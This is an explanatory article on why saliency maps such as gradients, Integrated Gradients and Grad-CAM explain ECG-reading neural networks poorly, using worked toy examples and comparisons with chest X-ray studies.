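# Limits of saliency maps for explaining neural networks that read electrocardiograms and other physiological signals

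## The electrocardiogram and the making of a saliency map

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The test is cheap and painless, and more than 300 million are performed each year (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, 2026). Neural networks, which are computer models that learn patterns from many examples, now read ECGs too. Some reproduce the diagnoses a cardiologist would make from the same trace. Others estimate things that doctors do not ordinarily diagnose from an ECG, such as weak pumping of the heart, anaemia and the risk of death within a year (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, 2026).

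Either kind of network outputs a probability without explaining it. Researchers often try to explain a prediction with a saliency map, a set of scores for how much each input sample or region mattered to that prediction. Software usually shows the scores as colours over the trace, and the map is also called a heatmap or attribution map. The score of a single sample, region or lead is called its relevance. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that researchers compute them from a trained model without changing it.

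### Waves, intervals and leads

A standard recording uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. The machine computes twelve traces, called leads, from the voltage differences between the electrodes. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) measure the heart's electrical activity in the vertical plane, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) measure it in the horizontal plane. All twelve show the same heartbeats from different angles, and simple arithmetic links the limb leads to one another.

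Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. The P wave comes first, as electrical activation spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex follows when activation reaches the ventricles, the large lower chambers. Their walls are thick, so the complex is usually the tallest part of the trace. The T wave appears as the ventricles recover. *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* (Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues, 2022) gives typical durations of 0.08 seconds for the P wave, 0.08 for the QRS complex and 0.16 for the T wave. Between waves the trace returns to a near-zero voltage called the isoelectric line.

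Cardiologists also measure the stretches between waves. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and includes the time an impulse takes to travel from the atria to the ventricles. The ST segment runs from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave and normally lies close to the isoelectric line. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave and lasts about 0.38 seconds.

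Depending on the diagnosis, the sign in an electrocardiogram may be a duration, a level or a shape. In first-degree atrioventricular block, the impulse takes too long to reach the ventricles, which lengthens the PR interval, though every wave may look normal. Acute myocardial infarction, a heart attack, often raises the ST segment above the isoelectric line in the leads that face the injured muscle. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* that people with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra conducting pathway that bypasses the normal relay between atria and ventricles. Part of the ventricles therefore activates early, and the QRS complex begins with a characteristic slurred ramp called the delta wave.

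Many diagnoses combine these signs. For left bundle branch block, a fault in the left ventricle's electrical conduction, Ayano and colleagues list a QRS complex longer than 0.12 seconds, broad single-peaked waves in leads I, V5 and V6, and no small initial Q wave in V5 and V6.

### From voltages to a prediction

A network receives an ECG as a table of numbers with T rows for the time steps and L columns for the leads. A ten-second, 12-lead recording with 250 readings per second gives 2,500 rows and 12 columns, or 30,000 samples. Input sizes vary widely. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues used 2.5-second excerpts at 100 readings per second, or 3,000 samples, in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2024).

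Most ECG networks are convolutional. A convolutional network slides short filters along the table. At each position, a filter multiplies the samples beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products. A function called the rectifier, or ReLU, then sets negative sums to zero. The resulting series of numbers is a feature map. Each later layer runs new filters over the previous layer's feature maps, so numbers deeper in the network depend on longer stretches of the recording. Many networks also shorten the feature maps from layer to layer. In the design of Ragonesi and colleagues, the network averages each feature map of the last layer and combines the averages into one score per diagnosis, called a logit. Another function then converts the logits into probabilities.

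In the common layout, where each lead enters as a separate channel, the very first layer already adds the leads together.

### The formulas

Let $x_i$ be one sample of the recording $x$, let $f(x)$ be the network's score for one diagnosis, and let $\phi_i$ be the relevance of sample $i$. The oldest method in common use takes the plain gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient saliency map assigns each voltage sample the rate at which the network's score for a diagnosis would change if the voltage at that sample rose very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought such maps to image recognition. Many implementations keep only the absolute value of this rate. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the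 map then no longer separates evidence for the diagnosis from evidence against it.

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the voltage itself:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A toy signal of three samples shows how much the two can differ. The samples are 0.1 millivolts (the top of a small P wave), 1.0 millivolt (the peak of a QRS complex) and 0 (a point on the isoelectric line), and the model is $f(x) = 6x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3$. The score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 0 = 2.6.

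| Sample | Voltage (mV) | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| QRS peak | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Isoelectric line | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The plain gradient ranks the P wave first and the QRS peak last, while gradient times input ranks the QRS peak first and assigns zero to the isoelectric sample. Both results are correct, because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at each sample, and gradient times input measures how much each sample contributed to the 2.6 compared with a flat line at zero. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of method local and the second global.

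Real networks are not linear, and there the gradient at the recording itself can mislead. Suppose that a score rises in step with one voltage up to 1 millivolt and then stays at 1. For a wave of 2 millivolts the gradient is zero, although removing the wave would take the whole score away. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line. The line starts at a reference input $x'$, a signal that stands for "no evidence" (a flat line, for example), and ends at the recording:

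$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the 2-millivolt wave and a flat reference input, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is therefore ½ and the relevance is 2 × ½ = 1, exactly what the wave added to the score. In general, the relevances sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The user chooses the reference input, and this choice changes the map.

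Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces a sample, or more often a whole stretch, with a neutral value and records the drop in the score:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with sample } i \text{ replaced})$$

Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs in this way in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The result depends on how much the user covers at once, because the effect of removing two pieces together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. For example, $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ is a crude model of a diagnosis that needs two signs at once. If both samples equal 1, setting either to zero reduces the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a relevance of 1. The relevances add up to 2, although the score to be divided between them is only 1.

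Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, settle such cases by averaging. Imagine the $N$ samples joining the recording one at a time, in random order, and let $v(S)$ be the score when only the samples in the set $S$ are present. The relevance of sample $i$ is the average change in the score at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

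In the product example, each sample gets ½, the same value that Integrated Gradients gives with a flat reference input. Computing the exact sum requires the score for every possible subset of samples. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, and an ECG has thousands. Practical versions such as KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP therefore estimate the values from a limited number of trials. They also require a definition of "absent" for a voltage.

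SmoothGrad is a repair for noisy gradient maps. It adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the recording many times over and averages the resulting gradients, usually as absolute values:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left|\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The user sets the strength of the noise. Stronger noise gives a steadier map, but the map then describes a wider range of signals similar to the recording rather than the recording alone.

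Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. To obtain a gradient, software works backwards from the output to the input, layer by layer. At a ReLU with input $z$, the ordinary rule lets the backward signal $g$ through only where $z$ was positive. Guided Backpropagation also demands that $g$ be positive:

$$g_{\text{new}} = g \cdot \mathbb{1}(z > 0)\cdot \mathbb{1}(g > 0)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The maps are sharp, but they are no longer gradients of the function the network computes.

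Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops at the last convolutional layer. Write $A^j_t$ for the value of that layer's feature map $j$ at position $t$, and $K$ for the number of positions. Then

$$\phi_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j A^j_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^j_t}$$

The weight $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly feature map $j$ raises the score on average, and the outer ReLU discards everything that counts against the diagnosis. The resulting map has only one value for each position in the last layer. *Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a 17-layer arrhythmia network small enough for a wearable device and obtained six values for each recording. Software has to stretch such a map to lay it over the trace, and the smooth colours make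 it look more precise than it is.

A saliency map can also fail to distinguish between leads. When Ragonesi and colleagues gave the network each lead as a separate channel, Grad-CAM produced one score per time step, with no separate scores for the leads. To score every sample in every lead, they had to treat the ECG as an image, with one row per time step and one column for each of the 12 leads, and train a different network with two-dimensional filters. Its accuracy was about the same (95.03% against 95.48%). They then multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, sample by sample, a combination known as Guided Grad-CAM.

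ECG papers also often use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and LIME. LRP and DeepLIFT pass the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Ancona and colleagues proved that one standard form of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. LIME perturbs segments of the recording and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

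### What researchers use the maps for

Wagner and colleagues distinguish three uses. One is auditing, which means checking before deployment that a model does not depend on accidents of its training data. *X-Beat* (2026) does this for a network that classifies images of ECGs, in which the page layout might reveal the answer. It presents Grad-CAM overlays on correct predictions as support for the claim that the decision "is grounded in the ECG trace itself". But in a separate test in the same paper, the network relied only "somewhat more" on the central, waveform-rich part of the image than on the periphery.

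Saliency maps can also be used for discovery. If a network can predict something that cardiologists cannot read from an ECG, a map might show where the information lies. *Automated diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease using deep learning*, from January 2026, describes a network that detects this lung disease from the ECG. Heatmaps from FullGrad, which is related to the gradient methods, mainly highlighted the P waves, which fits the known strain that the disease puts on the heart. Ragonesi and colleagues instead ranked the leads by their total relevance across all correctly classified test recordings, and V2 came first. They hope such rankings can guide new diagnostic rules.

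The remaining use is to help a clinician with the patient at hand by showing the map next to the prediction. Wagner and colleagues set this use aside because, in their view, only studies with cardiologists can assess it. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review from July 2026, reports that clinicians tend to take the maps as reassurance after the fact and seldom change a decision because of them.

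The technique is old by the standards of machine learning, but ECG researchers still use it. *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia*, a systematic review from January 2026, found that 59 of 121 studies used at least one explanation technique, and 18 of those used Grad-CAM. A smaller review in Portuguese from July 2026, *Inteligência Artificial Aplicada à Avaliação de Risco Cardiovascular Baseada em Eletrocardiograma*, covered networks that predict cardiovascular risk. Nine of its eleven studies reported using an explanation technique, most often saliency maps. In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) released an open toolkit that runs six saliency methods on any ECG model with the same few commands.

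Large projects also use saliency maps. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained two models on more than a million ECGs to recognise 77 conditions, and explained them with Grad-CAM and LIME. They tested accuracy on 881,403 recordings from eleven outside collections, but judged the maps by looking at examples and describe the result as qualitative insight only. *Multimodal deep learning approach for frailty classification*, from November 2026, also tests its maps less thoroughly than its accuracy. It shows Grad-CAM maps for two patients per class and concedes that no pattern of leads can be inferred from so few. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, from July 2026, tested its maps more thoroughly. It averaged Grad-CAM over the 50 most extreme predictions, then erased the highest-scoring regions and compared the effect with that of erasing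 random ones.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map can be good in two senses: faithfulness, or how closely it reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, or how closely it agrees with what a clinician would expect to matter.

Suppose a hospital records most of its heart attacks on one emergency-room machine that adds a faint electrical hum to every trace, and a network learns to predict heart attacks by detecting the hum. A saliency map that marks the hum in the flat stretches between beats is faithful, because it shows what the network used, but it is implausible, and a cardiologist might dismiss it as nonsense even though it exposes the fault. If the map for the same prediction marked a raised ST segment instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would help the faulty network pass an audit.

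Looking at example maps tests only whether they seem plausible. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) write that clinical researchers routinely use these maps but rarely evaluate them beyond a few illustrations, assuming that explanations that "look right" deserve trust. Sarpong and Commey describe a finding from image recognition that Guided Backpropagation maps stay visually similar when random numbers replace the network's learned weights, so a convincing map may depend little on what the network learned. Shaulian and colleagues note that even a faithful map that highlights a sensible region does not establish that the model is well calibrated, unbiased or likely to work in another hospital.

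Agreement between saliency methods is not a substitute for testing them. Jang and Jo ran six methods on one lead of one recording, for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder in which the normal P wave disappears. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM all marked the region of the P wave, and Jang and Jo conclude that the network relies on it. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, marked other places. The four methods that agree are not independent, since SmoothGrad averages plain gradients and Guided Grad-CAM includes the Grad-CAM map as a factor. The network may still rely on the P-wave region, but agreement among four of six methods is weak evidence that it does, and so is the fact that a cardiologist would have looked in the same place.

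## Why a highlighted region says less on an ECG than on an image

Saliency maps came to electrocardiography from image recognition, and Ragonesi and colleagues argue that they are harder to interpret on an ECG. They consider image maps relatively straightforward because images have "explicit semantics", such as edges and colours. Someone who sees a highlighted patch of a photograph can usually name the object in it. By contrast, they write, researchers only partly understand how an ECG trace relates to the electrical events in the heart muscle. They add that no formal mathematical framework exists for checking whether a highlighted feature has physiological meaning, so clinical experts have to judge.

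Their own experiment is a good test of this argument because they knew how every trace had arisen. All 8,842 ECGs came from a computer simulation of one healthy person's heart, with the extra conducting pathway of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome at varying sites. The network had to identify which of 24 regions contained the pathway. Because the ECGs were simulated, the team could compare the saliency maps with the voltages in the heart muscle. For one pathway in the outer wall of the right ventricle, the maps marked the delta wave and a second stretch of the trace, which coincided with the impulse entering the heart's normal fast-conducting fibres.

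Even this comparison did not show which property of the delta wave the network had used. One older set of rules for locating the pathway relies on whether the delta wave points up or down in certain leads. Other rules use the direction of the whole QRS complex or count its deflections. The network could also have used timing, because Ragonesi and colleagues chose not to align the recordings on their tallest peaks, in case the moment of early activation was informative. A highlighted delta wave is consistent with any of these. Since the physiology was fully known here, incomplete knowledge of it cannot be the only reason a highlighted region is hard to interpret.

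A saliency map for first-degree atrioventricular block can be hard to interpret even though cardiologists know well why a slow impulse lengthens the PR interval. Gaps in physiological knowledge matter more for predictions that doctors cannot make by looking at an ECG, such as a patient's age.

A saliency map assigns each score to a single sample or a small region, but much of the evidence in an ECG is a duration, a shape, a relation between beats or leads, or the absence of a wave.

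### A long PR interval

This hypothetical example compares two heartbeats with identical waves but different PR intervals. In both, the P wave rises from 0 to 0.1 millivolts in 40 milliseconds and returns to zero in another 40. The QRS complex begins with a rise of 1 millivolt in 20 milliseconds. The PR interval is 160 milliseconds in the first beat and 220 in the second, which counts as first-degree block because it exceeds the usual limit of 200. Up to the QRS complex, the only difference is that the second beat has 60 more milliseconds of isoelectric line.

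The model measures the interval. It finds the time $t_P$ at which the voltage first rises through 0.02 millivolts, on the P wave, and the time $t_Q$ at which it first rises through 0.2 millivolts, on the QRS complex:

$$f(x) = t_Q - t_P + 4\ \text{ms}$$

The first crossing comes 8 milliseconds after its wave begins and the second comes 4 milliseconds after, so the time between crossings is 4 milliseconds too short. Adding 4 milliseconds corrects this, and the model returns exactly 160 and 220.

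Raising the voltage slightly around a crossing moves the crossing earlier by the size of the rise divided by the slope of the trace. The P wave climbs at 0.0025 millivolts per millisecond, so an extra 0.01 millivolts there moves $t_P$ 4 milliseconds earlier and lengthens the measured interval by the same amount. The QRS complex climbs twenty times as steeply, so the same rise moves $t_Q$ only 0.2 milliseconds earlier and shortens the interval by that amount. A small rise in the flat stretch between the waves does not change the interval.

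| Part of the beat | Gradient at PR 160 ms (ms per mV) | Gradient at PR 220 ms (ms per mV) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the P wave | +400 | +400 |
| Flat stretch between the waves | 0 | 0 |
| Start of the QRS complex | −20 | −20 |

Both beats get the same scores, so the map of the abnormal beat is the map of the normal one with the QRS mark 60 milliseconds further to the right. Gradient times input also gives both beats the same scores, 8 milliseconds for the P wave and −4 for the QRS complex. Occluding the flat stretch with a flat line changes nothing, because the stretch is already flat. Removing the evidence for block would require cutting 60 milliseconds out of the recording and sliding the rest to the left, but the usual formulas only change voltages at fixed times.

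A cardiologist would probably expect colour between the waves, where the delay is. A faithful saliency map instead colours the edges of the two waves, which look normal, so a reader could easily conclude that the model had not detected the delay.

A trained network might instead contain a filter that responds to a long flat stretch with a bump on either side, and its gradient map could then colour the stretch itself. Both networks would detect the same block, so whether the flat part of a map is coloured depends on how the network obtains the duration. A reader cannot tell from the colours whether the network used the duration at all.

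One response is to give the stretch between two waves its own score. *ECG-aBcDe* (2025) converts an ECG into a string of letters for a language model, with lowercase letters for key points such as wave peaks and capitals for the segments between them. When the researchers asked the model about supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles, several segments received high weights, as did the R peaks, the tall peaks of the QRS complexes. This method can at least score a duration, but the scores are attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each letter and do not reliably show what determined the answer.

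### One T wave, several readings

Arends and colleagues note that a highlighted T wave could mean that the network uses the QT interval, the height of the wave or its shape. The QT interval ends where the T wave ends, so a network that measures the interval has to be sensitive to the signal there. A network that measures the height has to be sensitive near the peak, a few dozen milliseconds earlier. Smoothing can make the two networks' maps look alike.

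A long QT interval is a warning sign for a dangerous rhythm called torsades de pointes, but Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, explain that the interval's length alone separates high from low risk poorly. Drugs that block one particular potassium current lengthen the interval and make the rhythm more likely. Drugs that also inhibit sodium or calcium currents lengthen the interval too, but suppress the conditions for the arrhythmia. Much of the information that separates the two groups of drugs is in the shape of the T wave. If a network warned of drug-induced risk and its map highlighted the T wave, the doctor would need to know whether the network had measured the interval's length or recognised the wave's shape.

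An interval is also easier for a person to check than a shape. A doctor can compare an interval with a threshold, as Hutchinson and colleagues point out, but no threshold exists for a shape, and clinicians disagree when they judge one. Even an interval takes some care to check. In Hutchinson and colleagues' example, the normal and prolonged intervals differ by 66 milliseconds, which is less than 2 millimetres on standard ECG paper.

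A shape consists of differences between neighbouring voltages, and a saliency map can fail to show that a model uses those differences. Suppose a model looks for a sharp peak by computing $2x_2 - x_1 - x_3$ from three successive samples. The gradients for the three samples, in order, are −1, 2 and −1. Someone who sees the signed values can recover the pattern, at least for a model this simple. But many maps, including those of Ragonesi and colleagues, show absolute values, which here are 1, 2 and 1. A model that measured the average height around the peak could produce the same map.

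Hutchinson and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by changing the network's input images. They trained two identical networks on images of single heartbeats from a drug trial. One received plain black traces, and the other received traces with the area under the QT interval filled with colours from an established risk chart, which relates the interval to heart rate. They tested both on ECGs from people with epilepsy and applied eight saliency methods to every at-risk beat. With the colours, seven of the eight methods placed more relevance in the QT region at the first visit, and all eight did at the follow-up. Detection also improved, with the area under the curve at the first visit rising from 0.719 to 0.903 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

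The maps differed even though both pictures showed the same waveform, so a map depends partly on how the ECG is drawn. The gain in localisation is less impressive than it looks, because the colours filled the same part of the beat that the scoring rewarded. It also doesn't show whether the network used the length of the interval or the shape of the T wave, since both occupy the same region. The risk labels came from the chart, which uses only the interval and the heart rate, so a network could in principle match them without using the shape of the T wave.

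### Evidence in other leads and beats

Arends and colleagues give an example from heart attack diagnosis. A raised ST segment in leads V2 and V3 is not abnormal in itself, but it becomes a sign of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, when other leads show the opposite change or abnormal Q waves accompany it. A saliency map can highlight both the raised segment and the opposite change, but it cannot show that the network needed them together.

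Two models that combine ECG signs differently can produce the same saliency map. The model $f = x_1 x_2$ needs both signs, while $g = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ counts each sign as half the evidence, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent. When both signs are present, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a flat reference input give each sign ½ for either model, so a doctor who saw only the map could not tell which model was in use. But for a patient with only one sign, $f$ returns 0 and $g$ returns ½.

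Relations between beats raise the same problem. A beat is premature only in comparison with the beats before it, and an irregular rhythm is a pattern in the spacing of many beats. If a map highlights the R peaks, the network may have used their height, their shape or the time between them. *Cardiac Evidence Backtracking for Eating Behavior Monitoring using Collocative Electrocardiogram Imagining* (2025), a paper on detecting meals from the ECG, argues that conventional maps "can only tell which parts are more important than others", so it adds comparisons between pairs of wave types and arranges them in decision trees.

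### A wave that is not there

A missing P wave is evidence of atrial fibrillation, but no single voltage sample shows that the wave is missing. The samples where it should have been are close to zero.

Whether a saliency map marks the place where a P wave is missing depends on the formula. Let $x$ be the height of the P wave relative to a normal one, and let the score for atrial fibrillation be $f = 1 - x$. With no P wave, $x = 0$ and the score is 1. The plain gradient is −1, so the location appears on the map, because a bump there would lower the score. Gradient times input and occlusion with a flat line both give 0. Integrated Gradients gives 0 if the reference input is flat, but 1 if it is a beat with a normal P wave. In that case, the map shows the missing wave only because the user supplied one in the reference.

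Researchers have no agreed way to choose a replacement for a removed stretch of ECG. *GRAIL* (2026) points out that such a stretch has no standard "off" state, and that the flat line, noise or artificial signal researchers substitute often dominates the result. A flat line may itself be a sign of disease, whereas in an image one can at least imagine the background continuing behind a removed object.

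Atrial fibrillation removes the P waves and makes the spacing of the QRS complexes uneven, so a network can detect it from either sign or both. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* found that the location of relevance depended on how the researchers had trained the network. In some versions, part of the relevance lay on the P wave and on the stretch between the T wave and the next QRS complex. In others, it moved towards the QRS complex, especially the R peaks, in recordings both with and without fibrillation. The shift may mean that the network had switched from using the P waves to using the rhythm, which is plausible because R peaks are natural markers of rhythm. But the map shows only that the R peaks mattered, not whether the network used their timing or their height, and the diagnosis does not depend on height.

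### Relevance in other coordinates

If the evidence does not lie in individual samples, one remedy is to score something other than samples. In *Time series saliency maps* (2025), Kechris, Dan and Atienza start from a difference between images and signals that Ragonesi and colleagues do not mention. When objects overlap in an image, one hides the other, so each pixel belongs to a single object. In a recording, the sources add together, so a sample from a wrist sensor contains both the pulse and the movement of the arm. A high score for that sample does not show which of the two affected the model's output.

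Their method, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, first rewrites the recording in other coordinates, $z = T(x)$. The transform $T$ might give the strength of each frequency, for example. The model still receives ordinary voltages, which the inverse transform $T^{-1}$ restores, but the relevance goes to the new coordinates. For real-valued coordinates the formula is

$$\phi_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z' + \alpha(z - z')}\,d\alpha$$

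where $z'$ is the transformed reference input. Frequencies involve complex numbers, for which Kechris and colleagues derive an extended version. Completeness still holds.

One demonstration uses a network built by hand, so its workings are known. The network decides whether a plain oscillation has a frequency near 1 hertz or near 4. One filter passes slow oscillations, another passes fast ones, and the network compares how much of the signal gets through each. Ordinary Integrated Gradients marks time points at regular intervals along the wave, which explains very little. A version that attributes the output to frequencies instead of time points marks 1 hertz for a slow signal and 4 hertz for a fast one, which is how the network tells them apart.

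They then applied the method to a trained network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In one recording, the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, and the map highlighted the true heart frequency and twice that frequency. In another, the estimate was off by almost 27 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. A doctor or engineer could act on such a map. Across 15 people, deleting the top 3 per cent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3 per cent of time points changed it by 10. The comparison somewhat favours frequencies, because deleting one alters the whole recording, while deleting a time point alters only one sample.

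Frequencies suit heart rate because a rate is a frequency, but they would not help much with the PR interval. Delaying the QRS complex by 60 milliseconds shifts the timing of its frequency components but not their strength, so the evidence would spread over many coordinates. For the invented interval model, it would work better to describe each beat by the shape of its P wave, the shape of its QRS complex and the PR interval. With the 160-millisecond beat as the reference input, both shapes match the reference and receive a relevance of zero, and the interval receives the full 60 milliseconds.

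However, someone has to know beforehand that the interval belongs on the list. Kechris and colleagues also require a transform that can be reversed exactly, and three such coordinates cannot reproduce the noise and odd beats in real recordings. They warn that a poor choice of coordinates produces clean-looking maps that may mislead. If a network had learned to use something outside the list, the map would still look tidy but would show only what was on the list.

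### Are image maps any clearer?

Saliency maps on medical images may be harder to read than the comparison so far has assumed. The most thorough tests have used chest X-rays. In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published a benchmark called CheXlocalize. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and three other radiologists marked the same images to measure human performance. A saliency map counted as a hit if its highest point fell inside the outline. The researchers tested seven saliency methods, and according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the maps consistently performed worse than the radiologists. They did particularly badly on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

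Other researchers have since reused the outlines. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) used the same hit rate to compare language models that accept images with the radiologists and with Grad-CAM. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) repeated the original comparison with two newly trained networks. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5 per cent of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer. The radiologists' hit rate was 88.8 per cent.

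They also tested whether a plausible map indicates a correct prediction. For each prediction, they measured how strongly the relevance was concentrated on the chest rather than the image margins. At the hospital that supplied the training data, this measure separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false alarms no better than chance, and the network's own confidence did better. At two hospitals in Hanoi, concentrated maps did go with correct findings, but adding the measure to an error detector tuned at the original hospital made the detector worse. At that hospital, predictions with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often once confidence was taken into account. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure of plausibility, and a cardiologist reading an ECG map would look for finer detail. Still, anyone who trusts a prediction because the heatmap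 is in a sensible place is making a similar judgement.

X-rays also undermine the more general explanations of why images should be easier. Ribs, lung and heart overlap in an X-ray, so a single pixel combines information from several structures. Some findings also depend on measurements. Radiologists usually call a heart enlarged when it is more than half as wide as the chest. Chapagai and colleagues found that the convolutional network's map hit the marked region in 96.4 per cent of such cases at the training hospital, but every chest X-ray shows a heart, and the hit does not show whether the network compared the two widths. The evidence can also be an absence, as in a collapsed lung, where part of the chest lacks the fine markings of normal lung tissue.

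The contrast that Ragonesi and colleagues draw therefore needs narrowing, because recognising what is in a picture does not make its saliency map reliable, and the regions of an ECG have names too. The difference is that the highlighted place is itself the evidence more often on an image than on an ECG. If a network reports a lung nodule and the map marks a spot, a radiologist can look there and see whether a nodule is present. This works for many findings in images, though by no means all. On an ECG it works for a few, such as an extra spike from a pacemaker. For most diagnoses, the marked wave is present in healthy people too, and the doctor has to measure it, compare it with other leads or beats, or notice what is missing. Arends and colleagues rank explanations of ECG networks from 0 to 5, with saliency maps at level 1 (localisation), naming the feature at level 3, and explaining why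 it supports the diagnosis at level 4. When a map marks a nodule, the viewer can identify the feature without help. When the feature is a PR interval of 220 milliseconds, the viewer can measure it on the trace but still not know whether the network measured it.

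## How scoring formulas and reference inputs favour tall waves

The wave a saliency map highlights also depends on the formula behind the map. Several popular formulas multiply by the voltage, so they tend to give the tall QRS complex high scores and flat stretches scores near zero, even if the network relies heavily on one of those stretches.

### How voltage enters the score

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each sample by the voltage there. On the isoelectric line the voltage is zero, so the score is zero however large the gradient, as in the three-sample signal earlier. Real recordings contain some noise. If the voltage on the line were 0.02 millivolts, the gradient there would have to be 60 times the gradient at a 1.2-millivolt peak for the two samples to score the same.

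Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the recording and the reference input. If the reference is a flat line at zero, this difference is the voltage again:

$$\phi_i = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Averaging the gradient solves the problem of a score that has stopped rising, but the average is still multiplied by the voltage. Koenen and Wright (2024) explain in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that gradient times input and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both implicitly use zero as the baseline, without the user choosing it.

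A toy model of ischaemia shows how much depends on the choice. It uses two voltages, the height of the R peak and the level of the ST segment, and gives the ST segment six times the weight:

$$\text{score} = 1 \times R + 6 \times ST$$

The patient has an R peak of 1.2 millivolts and an ST segment raised by 0.1 millivolts, so the score is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. A normal beat with the same R peak and no ST elevation scores 1.2.

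| Method | R peak | ST segment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient times input, or Integrated Gradients from a flat line | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients from the normal beat | 0 | 0.6 |

Each row is correct but measures something different. The gradient again gives the effect of a slight rise in voltage. The second row breaks down the difference between this recording and a flat line, most of which comes from the R peak. The third breaks down the difference between this patient's beat and the normal beat, which lies entirely in the ST segment. A doctor who asks why the network flagged possible ischaemia probably wants the third result, but software that uses zero as its reference gives the second.

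With a flat reference, the map also changes with features unrelated to the disease. If another patient has the same ST elevation and an R peak of 2.4 millivolts, the ST segment's share of the relevance falls from a third to a fifth.

Koenen and Wright found the same dependence in a network they trained on artificial data. The outcome was a sum of several terms, and one of the inputs averaged 2. With the same network and data, that input contributed about 2 to a typical prediction when measured from zero, but about nothing when measured from its own average.

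These formulas favour values far from zero on the scale the network receives. They favour tall waves only because the isoelectric line usually lies near zero on that scale. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrated this dependence on scale with handwritten digits. It compared two networks that computed the same function, one from images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from the same images coded from −1 to 0. The plain gradient gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gave different ones.

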